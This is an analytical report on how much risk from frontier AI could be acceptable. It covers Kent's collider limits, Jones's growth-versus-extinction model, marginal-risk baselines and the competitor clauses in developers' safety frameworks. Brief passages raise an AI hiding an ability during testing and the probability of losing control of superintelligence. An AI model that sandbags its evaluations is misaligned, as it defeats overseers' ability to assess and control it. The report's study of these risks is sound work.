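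*Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) compares the cost-benefit standard with two others, one requiring a safe level of risk and the other requiring every feasible precaution. Keating gives priority to avoiding harm and appeals to what philosophers call the separateness of persons. A patient who accepts a dangerous operation bears the risk and also gets the benefit. But when a developer releases the biology model, some people get the medicines and others may die in the attack, and the first group's gain doesn't compensate the second. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that people also die if the developer withholds the model, and that the separateness of persons also applies to patients who die for lack of a medicine.

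### Three value judgements

Whichever method it uses, a developer has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how cautious to be when its estimates are poor.

Whether a model's benefits outweigh its harms depends heavily on which benefits the developer counts. A general-purpose model also writes software and teaches languages. If the developer weighs all of these benefits against the risk of a biological attack, a popular model may be allowed more of that risk than an unpopular one, even though those uses don't require knowledge of pathogens. The acceptable risk also depends on the alternative to release. If the developer could still save 95 of the 100 lives by offering the biology functions only to vetted laboratories, opening them to everyone would save only five more. That could justify at most a 0.5% chance of an attack that kills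 1,000 people.

Some official guidance tells regulators to ignore benefits when a risk is above the unacceptable limit. Koessler and colleagues read this as a rule for applying a limit, not for setting one. If a developer weighs the benefits again each time a model exceeds the limit, the limit doesn't constrain its decisions.

Safeguards take money and time, and they also burden users. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will turn away some people who are working on vaccines. The developer could allow for this by setting a looser limit, or it could keep a firm upper limit and reduce risk below it to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ALARP seems the better choice, because a looser limit would let the developer leave out safeguards that are easy to add as well as those that are burdensome. The developer would still have to say whose losses count. Lost research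 harms the public, while lost sales mainly hurt the company, which has an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

Caution matters most when estimates are poor. Suppose the developer's limit is 5 in a million a year, and its analysts think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 100 in a million. The more likely figure is well within the limit, but the probability-weighted average is about 11 in a million, more than double the limit. The developer has to decide in advance whether it will compare the most likely figure or the average with the limit.

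A developer deciding whether to release a biology model can make two kinds of mistake. If it releases a model that is too dangerous, people may die in an attack, and if it holds back a model that is safe enough, patients wait longer for treatment. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn against too much caution, because they think society often gives too much weight to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies. For the biology model, irreversibility is the stronger consideration, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back published weights. That argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, since the company can withdraw it. Delay also causes irreversible harm when patients die waiting for treatment.

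### Whether these precedents apply to AI

Some participants at the 2025 meeting in France doubted that AI could have limits like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to the organisers' account. They argued that frontier models are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that the models have so many uses that the risks are hard to estimate. Other participants answered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

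In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should give numerical risk estimates because so little is known. They expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they want developers to publish the estimates that persuade them to continue. They argue that established industries put a number on their uncertainty even when it is a guess, and that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

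A limit need not cover every harm to which a model contributes, which partly solves the problem of general-purpose use. Koessler and colleagues think a limit may be especially justified for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company can take responsibility. This keeps the list of harms manageable, but it doesn't help to add up the benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits, but such an analysis needs more data than the other methods.

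Adversaries are harder to deal with than hazards like corrosion, because an attacker who meets a good filter will look for another way in. Collman and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, a defender who covers 99% of the possible routes may stop only 1% of attacks. Records of past attacks are therefore a poor guide to the next one. The relevant information is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Unlike a reactor or aircraft, an AI system might also interfere with its own assessment, for example by hiding an ability during a test.

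These differences weaken the case for borrowing the numbers more than the case for borrowing the ideas behind them. An AI regulator could set two limits and apply ALARP between them, or require much lower probabilities for larger death tolls, without assuming that a model resembles a reactor. But that industry's experience would not justify using the Dutch or the UK figure for AI.

The F/N diagram would also need a longer scale to cover AI risks. The example that Koessler and colleagues reproduce from an international standard stops at 10,000 deaths. Collman and colleagues point out that the worst failure of a construction project can't kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction.

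## How much risk of an irreversible global catastrophe could be acceptable

During the Second World War, physicists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would not proceed if the chances of vaporising the earth were "more than approximately three in one million". Calculation "proved the figures slightly less", so the project continued. The novelist Pearl Buck gave this account in a newspaper supplement in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the paragraph.

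### What the sources support about Compton's limit

It is unclear whether Compton ever set this limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) infers that he did, because Compton never corrected Buck's account and had good reason to if it was wrong. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Buck also reports Compton saying that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind, which, taken literally, implies a limit of zero.

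It is even more doubtful that anyone calculated Compton's figure. Kent found nothing like a probability in the physicists' written analysis. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the test in July 1945, and Physics Today concludes that physicists could not yet call ignition impossible.

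The number has also changed in the retelling. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give one in three million, nine times lower than Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times higher than Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

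With today's population of 8 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 24,000 expected deaths. Even if Compton did accept a risk of that size, he was racing against Nazi Germany, and few other projects could claim a comparable reason.

### Kent's limits for a particle collider

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, took up the question after a dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and used this to calculate an upper limit on the probability of disaster.

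One group put the upper bound on the risk of the collider destroying the Earth at 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years, and wrote that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At the same rate, the bound would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Another group said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

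Neither group had said how improbable a catastrophe needed to be. Kent multiplied the bound of 2 in 100 million by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that the collider would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He considered a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain deaths of 120 people, because people are generally averse to risking very large losses. The upper bound was therefore too high to show that the experiment was safe, though Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero.

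He then derived a limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which he read as allowing at most a 1 in a million chance per year of an event that kills about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so the limit for an event that kills everyone should be about a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year (1 in a quadrillion). Next he counted future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive today, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

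The same scaling works for the other limits in this report. A 1 in a million chance per year of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths a year, even though a 1 in a million risk of death per year sounds strict for one person. The UK limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths. Killing everyone on Earth would mean 8 million times as many deaths, so the limit would shrink in proportion to 1 in 8 trillion. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the death toll, and extending it to 8 billion deaths gives a figure even lower than Kent's lowest.

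| Starting point | Scaling | Yearly limit for an event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| UK transport limit, 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths | In proportion to deaths | 1 in 8 trillion (about 10⁻¹³) |
| UK radioactive waste rules, 1 in a million for about 5 deaths | In proportion to deaths | About 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same rules, counting future generations | In proportion to lives lost | About 10⁻²² |
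| Dutch nuclear limit, 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths | Square of deaths | About 10⁻²³ |

No regulator wrote these rules with human extinction in mind, and a rule for five deaths may not hold for a billion times as many. Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a figure. He also accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit, but then its supporters should say that the benefits justify the risk and stop calling it negligible.

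Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify imposing an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of old age. Whatever the right number is, he recommended that people agree on the acceptable risk well before the experiment and that the debate include experts who have no stake in the experiment.

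### When the safety argument might be wrong

A limit of 1 in 8 trillion is also extremely hard to verify. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, which gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the reader should estimate the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

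A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons of energy. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 because, although they understood the physics, they had left one reaction out of their model.

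The collider's safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected calculation still gave a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, so the mistake did no harm, but experts had missed it in the original report.

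In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a 1 in a million chance of error "far from negligible" when the possible result is global catastrophe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that somebody made a mistake is far greater than that.

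Some readers object that if a small chance of error matters this much, nobody could safely drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to cause disaster. Other readers point out that their argument about error might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong, the reader's estimate in the example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

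Suppose an AI developer must keep the yearly chance of extinction below 1 in 8 trillion, and its safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The developer would need to show that even if the argument failed, the chance of extinction would be below 1 in 8 billion. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show this, so in practice the limit would ban any system that could plausibly cause extinction.

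A claim of safety is stronger when several independent arguments support it. Mangano's study first argued that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay. If that was wrong, known physics suggested that the black holes would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, the survival of certain dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But an AI system that hid an ability during testing could undermine several of a developer's arguments at once, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk.

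### Why large benefits might justify a much larger risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) arrives at limits many orders of magnitude higher because he counts the benefits. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the higher standard of living.

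To compare lives with money, Jones takes the value of a year of life in the United States to be about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction per year, the expected loss from running it for another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth running. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12% and society should never switch it on. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

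As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. In the 1% case, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. Economists often describe its shape with a number, γ (gamma). A higher γ means extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer.

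When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 33%. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, it should accept only a 2% chance of extinction.

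In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for an AI that brings 10% growth, and for one that immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considers the case where the AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
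|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The results vary so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, if death counts as 0 and a year at today's average US consumption counts as 6, infinite consumption counts as only 7. Giving up a certain 6 for a gamble on 7 would justify a risk of death of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%. Jones's figure is half that because ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide part of the gain without the gamble. With γ at 1 there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

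The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. In a simple case where the same number of people are born each year and all live twice as long, a utilitarian who gives future people full weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. When Jones gives the future much more weight in his model, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 3 falls to 0.9% if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91% if the death rate halves. Kent also gave future people a great deal of weight, but arrived at an acceptable risk of 10⁻²² a year. Much of the difference is that Kent counted only the future lives that extinction would prevent, while Jones also counted the benefit to future people if the gamble succeeds.

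The highest acceptable risks depend on the halved death rate, which Jones assumes rather than forecasts. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and adopting that view would lower the acceptable risks.

Jones's model also leaves out the option of making the AI safer before using it. People would then lose only the benefits they would have had during the delay. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the choice of a pause to the model. An August 2025 correction replaced the paper's original code, which had missed the best solutions, and in the new results a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, listed among the sources for his talk *Artificial Intelligence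 and Economic Growth* (2025).

### The Compton constant and what experts expect

Engels and colleagues use the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans will lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They hope to estimate it from experiments in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They also show how the risk accumulates over repeated attempts. If each attempt carries a 10% chance of losing control, the chance of still being in control after seven attempts is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

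Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence should calculate this probability, and that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. His own estimate of 90% should be treated with caution, because the paper's experiments used fairly simple games, and Engels and colleagues say that realistic tests are still needed. The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, whereas Buck credited Compton with setting a limit on it, so a company could publish a figure of 5% without saying whether it considered that acceptable.

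Other experts' estimates of the probability of losing control of AI vary widely. According to Engels and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given an estimate high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the probability at about 10–20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily kill everyone, so these estimates are not directly comparable with limits on extinction risk.

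If loss of control did mean extinction, Amodei's lower figure of 10% would be about 33,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. It would also exceed Jones's limits for γ of 2 or 3, unless the AI greatly extended people's lives, in which case it would be well within them.

These figures are forecasts, not tolerances, so a person who expects a 10% chance of disaster may think that the world should accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance. The same person may still work at an AI company because they believe others would otherwise build the technology less carefully. But when a developer's leader states such a forecast, outsiders have reason to ask what level of risk would make the developer stop.

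### Whether these probabilities mean anything

Bethe's objection to Compton's figure also applies to AI. The laws of physics either allowed the atmosphere to ignite or did not, and a probability only described how much the physicists knew. There is no record of past superintelligent systems from which to calculate a failure rate, and experts who have studied the subject for years give estimates ranging from almost zero to 90%. A sceptic can reasonably say that such numbers reflect people's attitudes and are weak evidence about the danger.

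*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, though they had no large statistical trials to support them. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on expert judgement. When doing nothing also has consequences, decision-makers have to use the estimates they have. The paper also rejects the charge that worrying about AI means letting a tiny probability of an enormous disaster dictate every decision, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

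The reply is convincing when the limit is very low. Suppose a developer's limit for extinction risk is one in a million, and it thinks there is a 99% chance that LeCun is right and the risk is zero. If it gives the remaining 1% to the view that the risk is 10%, its average estimate is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times its limit. To stay within the limit, it would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the higher figure was wrong. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to see that it lacks the evidence to be that sure. With a limit between 2% and 30%, as in most of Jones's cases where γ is 2 or 3, the decision could depend entirely on whose forecast the developer believed, which would make the sceptics' objection much harder to answer.

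## Total risk or added risk

People attempted biological attacks and cyberattacks long before AI models could help them. A developer that sets a limit for either harm must decide whether the limit covers the total risk or only the part its model adds. For a takeover by superintelligent AI, total and added risk are nearly the same, since the risk would not exist if nobody built such a system.

Total risk is the likelihood and severity of a harm from every source once the model is in use. Marginal risk is the difference between total risk and a baseline, such as the risk if the developer had not released the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are so rare that there is little evidence for estimating the total. For example, a developer can give one group of volunteers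 the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well they do on the same task.

### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

The imaginary developer from earlier promised that its models would not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people by more than 5 in a million. Suppose a regulator also sets a ceiling of 20 in a million on the total probability. The probability is 40 in a million without the developer's new model and 42 in a million with it. The model passes the developer's test, because it adds only 2 in a million, but fails the regulator's. Even a model that added no risk would fail the regulator's test, because the total was already above the ceiling.

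A model can also stay within the limit on total risk but exceed the limit on added risk. Suppose the same two limits apply to loss of control, which had almost no chance of killing 1,000 people before this model existed and now has a chance of 8 in a million. The total is well under the limit of 20 in a million, but the model has added more than the 5 in a million allowed.

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer limits on marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattack, rather than creating a new one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its method estimates each step of an attack without language models, mostly from historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control has no comparable history from which to estimate a baseline.

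A limit on marginal risk should state the increase in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In a country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill one, the first means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every twenty years. Percentages can mislead about AI in the same way. A model that doubled a one-in-a-billion risk would sound alarming but add almost no risk, while one that increased cybercrime by 5% could cost a great deal.

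### The choice of baseline

The new biology model added 2 in a million to the probability of an attack, compared with a world that already had today's AI models. Suppose that the probability without any AI would be 15 in a million, and that criminals always use the most helpful tool they can get. Compared with a world without AI, the new model would then add 27 in a million, more than five times the developer's limit. The two results differ only because the baseline changed.

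| Baseline | Who has used it |
|---|---|
| No AI | *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* |
| Tools or working practices of a fixed year | OpenAI, with 2021 for biological and chemical weapons and 2024 for AI research |
| A company's own previous model | The UK AI Security Institute, in testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools and models available today | Microsoft and Amazon |
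| Competitors' models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for at least some decisions |

OpenAI treats a model as having High biological capability if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT. This baseline stays the same regardless of what other companies release.

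In 2025, Google DeepMind removed the fixed dates from the baseline in one of its thresholds for automated AI research. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the research group SaferAI, the threshold had referred to progress substantially faster than "2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", so the baseline could rise as AI speeds up research.

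Koessler and colleagues also note that a baseline of current AI systems might or might not include the developer's own. If it does, a company that released a dangerous model last year can use that model to show that this year's adds little risk.

### Whether withholding a model prevents harm

The case for comparing a model with others already available rests on three premises:

1. People who want to cause harm can already get another model that would help them as much.
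2. The safeguards on that other model are no obstacle to them.
3. If the developer withholds or guards its own model, they will use the other one.

If all three are true, withholding the model prevents no harm, and its legitimate users lose the benefits for nothing.

The argument is strongest when the other model's weights are public, because nobody can then withdraw that model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it warns that a comparison on the day of release can't show how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections. It also says that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available.

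Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish the first two premises about a rival. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Published test scores for a rival's model may be exaggerated or come from tests that aren't comparable. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behavior.

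The third premise fits a determined attacker, who will look for the least protected model, but not someone whose mental health deteriorates after months of conversation with a chatbot. Accidental harm of this kind is likely to grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models, so a company that drops its safeguards adds to the harm even if a competitor dropped them first. Even determined attackers may gain from having both companies' models, because each may help with steps the other handles badly.

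### How small increases add up

Suppose developers release ten models in turn, and each model raises the existing risk by 10%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the ten models multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The table starts from the earlier figure of 40 in a million a year.

| Release | Risk afterwards, per million | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
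|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 44.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2nd | 48.4 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 4th | 58.6 | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| 10th | 103.7 | 9.4 | 63.7 |

All ten models would pass a rule that allowed each to raise the risk by 10%. The fourth would exceed an absolute limit of 5 in a million per release, but that limit would only slow the growth in risk, since ten models that each added 4.9 in a million would still raise it from 40 to 89. If five developers each released two models a year, all ten releases would happen within twelve months.

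*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. It particularly opposes judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one. Ziosi and colleagues describe the danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing.

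A defender of marginal risk could correctly reply that a model no more dangerous than its predecessor adds no risk, however many such models developers release. But developers usually release new models because they are more capable than the old ones, and the risk grows when a company treats a small increase in risk as zero.

A different problem arises when developers point to one another to justify a release. Suppose two companies have each built a model that could help with a biological attack, and neither has released it. The risk is 15 in a million. If either company releases its model without safeguards, the risk rises to 40 in a million. A second release doesn't raise it further, because criminals need only one model. Each company expects the other to release and concludes that its own release will add no risk. Both then release, and the risk rises by 25 in a million, for which neither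 accepts responsibility.

The "but-for" test described earlier produces the same result, since an attack would have been just as likely if either company alone had withheld its model. Koessler and colleagues warn that including competitors' expected systems in the baseline could lead to this outcome, with each company acting recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

### Clauses that let developers relax their safeguards

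By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, and could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area only if:

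- it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledged the change;
- it kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim.

Public acknowledgement is useful because it lets outsiders count the changes. The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is weaker than it sounds. If the rival's filter stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep that promise with a filter that stopped 25%, even if its previous one had stopped 99%. Much therefore depends on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, which OpenAI does not define. The more dangerous the rival's model is, the easier it is to argue that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would make no difference.

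The clause also weakens the fixed 2021 baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but can then look at today's competitors to decide how strong those safeguards must be. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so rivals can influence a decision even if nobody invokes the clause. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no such provision, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again.

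Anthropic widened its exception in stages. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. From October 2024 it needed only to find that another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version kept this clause. Version 3, in 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

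Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but said it might adjust a model's security level if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker security. Reviewers disagree about when the company first allowed comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues date the idea to the February version. SaferAI found nothing in that version that allowed such comparisons to justify deployment, and says the September version introduced such a provision.

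Meta built the comparison into its main threshold. A model is "critical" only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this definition means that two equally dangerous models from different companies would each keep the other below the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison less explicitly. Microsoft considers how much a model helps beyond other available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools.

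### The developers' reasons and their critics

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain their clauses in any detail. Anthropic argues that if another company has already released an equally capable model without equivalent protection, the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be small. OpenAI argues that such a release would limit how much its safeguards could reduce the risk. Both arguments depend on the premises about availability discussed above.

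Another likely reason is that a company may fall behind if it keeps its safeguards while others don't, although Williams and colleagues did not find this reason stated in any framework. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a fixed standard could handicap development if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a moving one may allow "risk creep". It leaves the choice open. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety has commercial value because it can attract customers and staff.

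In its review, SaferAI objects that these clauses tie the companies' standards together, so a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the others. Williams and colleagues point out that this could happen suddenly, because a single careless release might give several companies grounds to weaken their safeguards at once. These objections concern what the clauses permit, and do not show that any company has used one.

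Ziosi and colleagues write that most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline, whereas AI companies choose different ones. An outsider therefore can't add up the companies' claims, and several reports of small marginal risk may create a false sense of safety.

Relative standards can work well in other industries. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. As the best trains become safer, new trains have to match them. A clause that refers to the least careful competitor instead allows safety standards to fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

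### Possible repairs

The simplest solution is to use a fixed baseline for decisions about safeguards as well as capabilities. A developer would then report how much risk its model adds to the level in, say, 2021, and competitors' releases could not lower that figure. But the developer might have to withhold a model even when an equally dangerous one is freely available, and withholding it would not protect anyone from deliberate attacks. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools.

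A regulator could instead cap the cumulative increase. If it let AI add at most 20 in a million to the starting level of 40, it would permit only the first four of the ten releases in the table, because the fifth would bring the increase to 24.4. This cap is equivalent to a ceiling of 60 in a million on the total risk, as long as the risk from other causes stays the same. As with the industry-wide limit described earlier, no company could apply the cap alone.

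Developers could also keep the competitor clauses but narrow them. The case for an exception is strongest when a rival model's weights are already public, because protecting a model's weights from thieves achieves little if they can download an equivalent one. The EU's code of practice appears to accept comparisons with open models for security measures. A company could limit its clause to such cases, have an independent evaluator confirm that the two models are equally capable, and keep its protections against accidental harm. It could also exclude its own earlier models and its competitors' expected releases from the baseline, so that it couldn't use either as an excuse.

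A cumulative cap would still be unfair to latecomers. The fifth developer in the table might be more careful than the first four, but those four would already have used nearly all of the permitted increase. A regulator could make room by requiring the earlier developers to strengthen their safeguards. That would not work if they had already published their weights, and the fifth developer might then have to wait until society had better defences against an attack.

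## From a tolerance to capability tests and required safeguards

Engineers can measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly, or how many dangerous requests get past its filter, but they can't directly measure how much the model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack. To connect test results to a risk tolerance, a developer needs a risk model, which takes them as one of its inputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both setting out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is.

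Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used event trees, which follow the possible consequences of something going wrong, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its causes. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers use a risk model to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed their tolerance, and make those their capability thresholds.

### Writing the scenario and estimating each step

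The following example and all its numbers are invented. A developer will accept an increase of no more than 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. This limit is 200 times looser than the earlier one of 5 in a million, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

The developer first writes down a scenario in which a small group plans a biological attack, obtains materials, produces a pathogen and releases it. The developer estimates that twenty groups try this each year. It then asks experts how likely a group is to succeed at each step if it has completed the earlier ones. The experts answer once for a world without the model and once for a world where every group can use the model without safeguards.

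| Step | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | 20% | 50% |
| Obtain the materials | 20% | 20% |
| Produce the pathogen | 5% | 20% |
| Release it and kill more than 1,000 people | 5% | 5% |
| All four steps | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives each group's chance of success. Without the model, the chance that at least one of the twenty groups succeeds in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰, or about 0.2%. With the unguarded model, it is 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰, or about 2%. The model therefore adds about 1.8 percentage points, eighteen times the increase the developer will accept.

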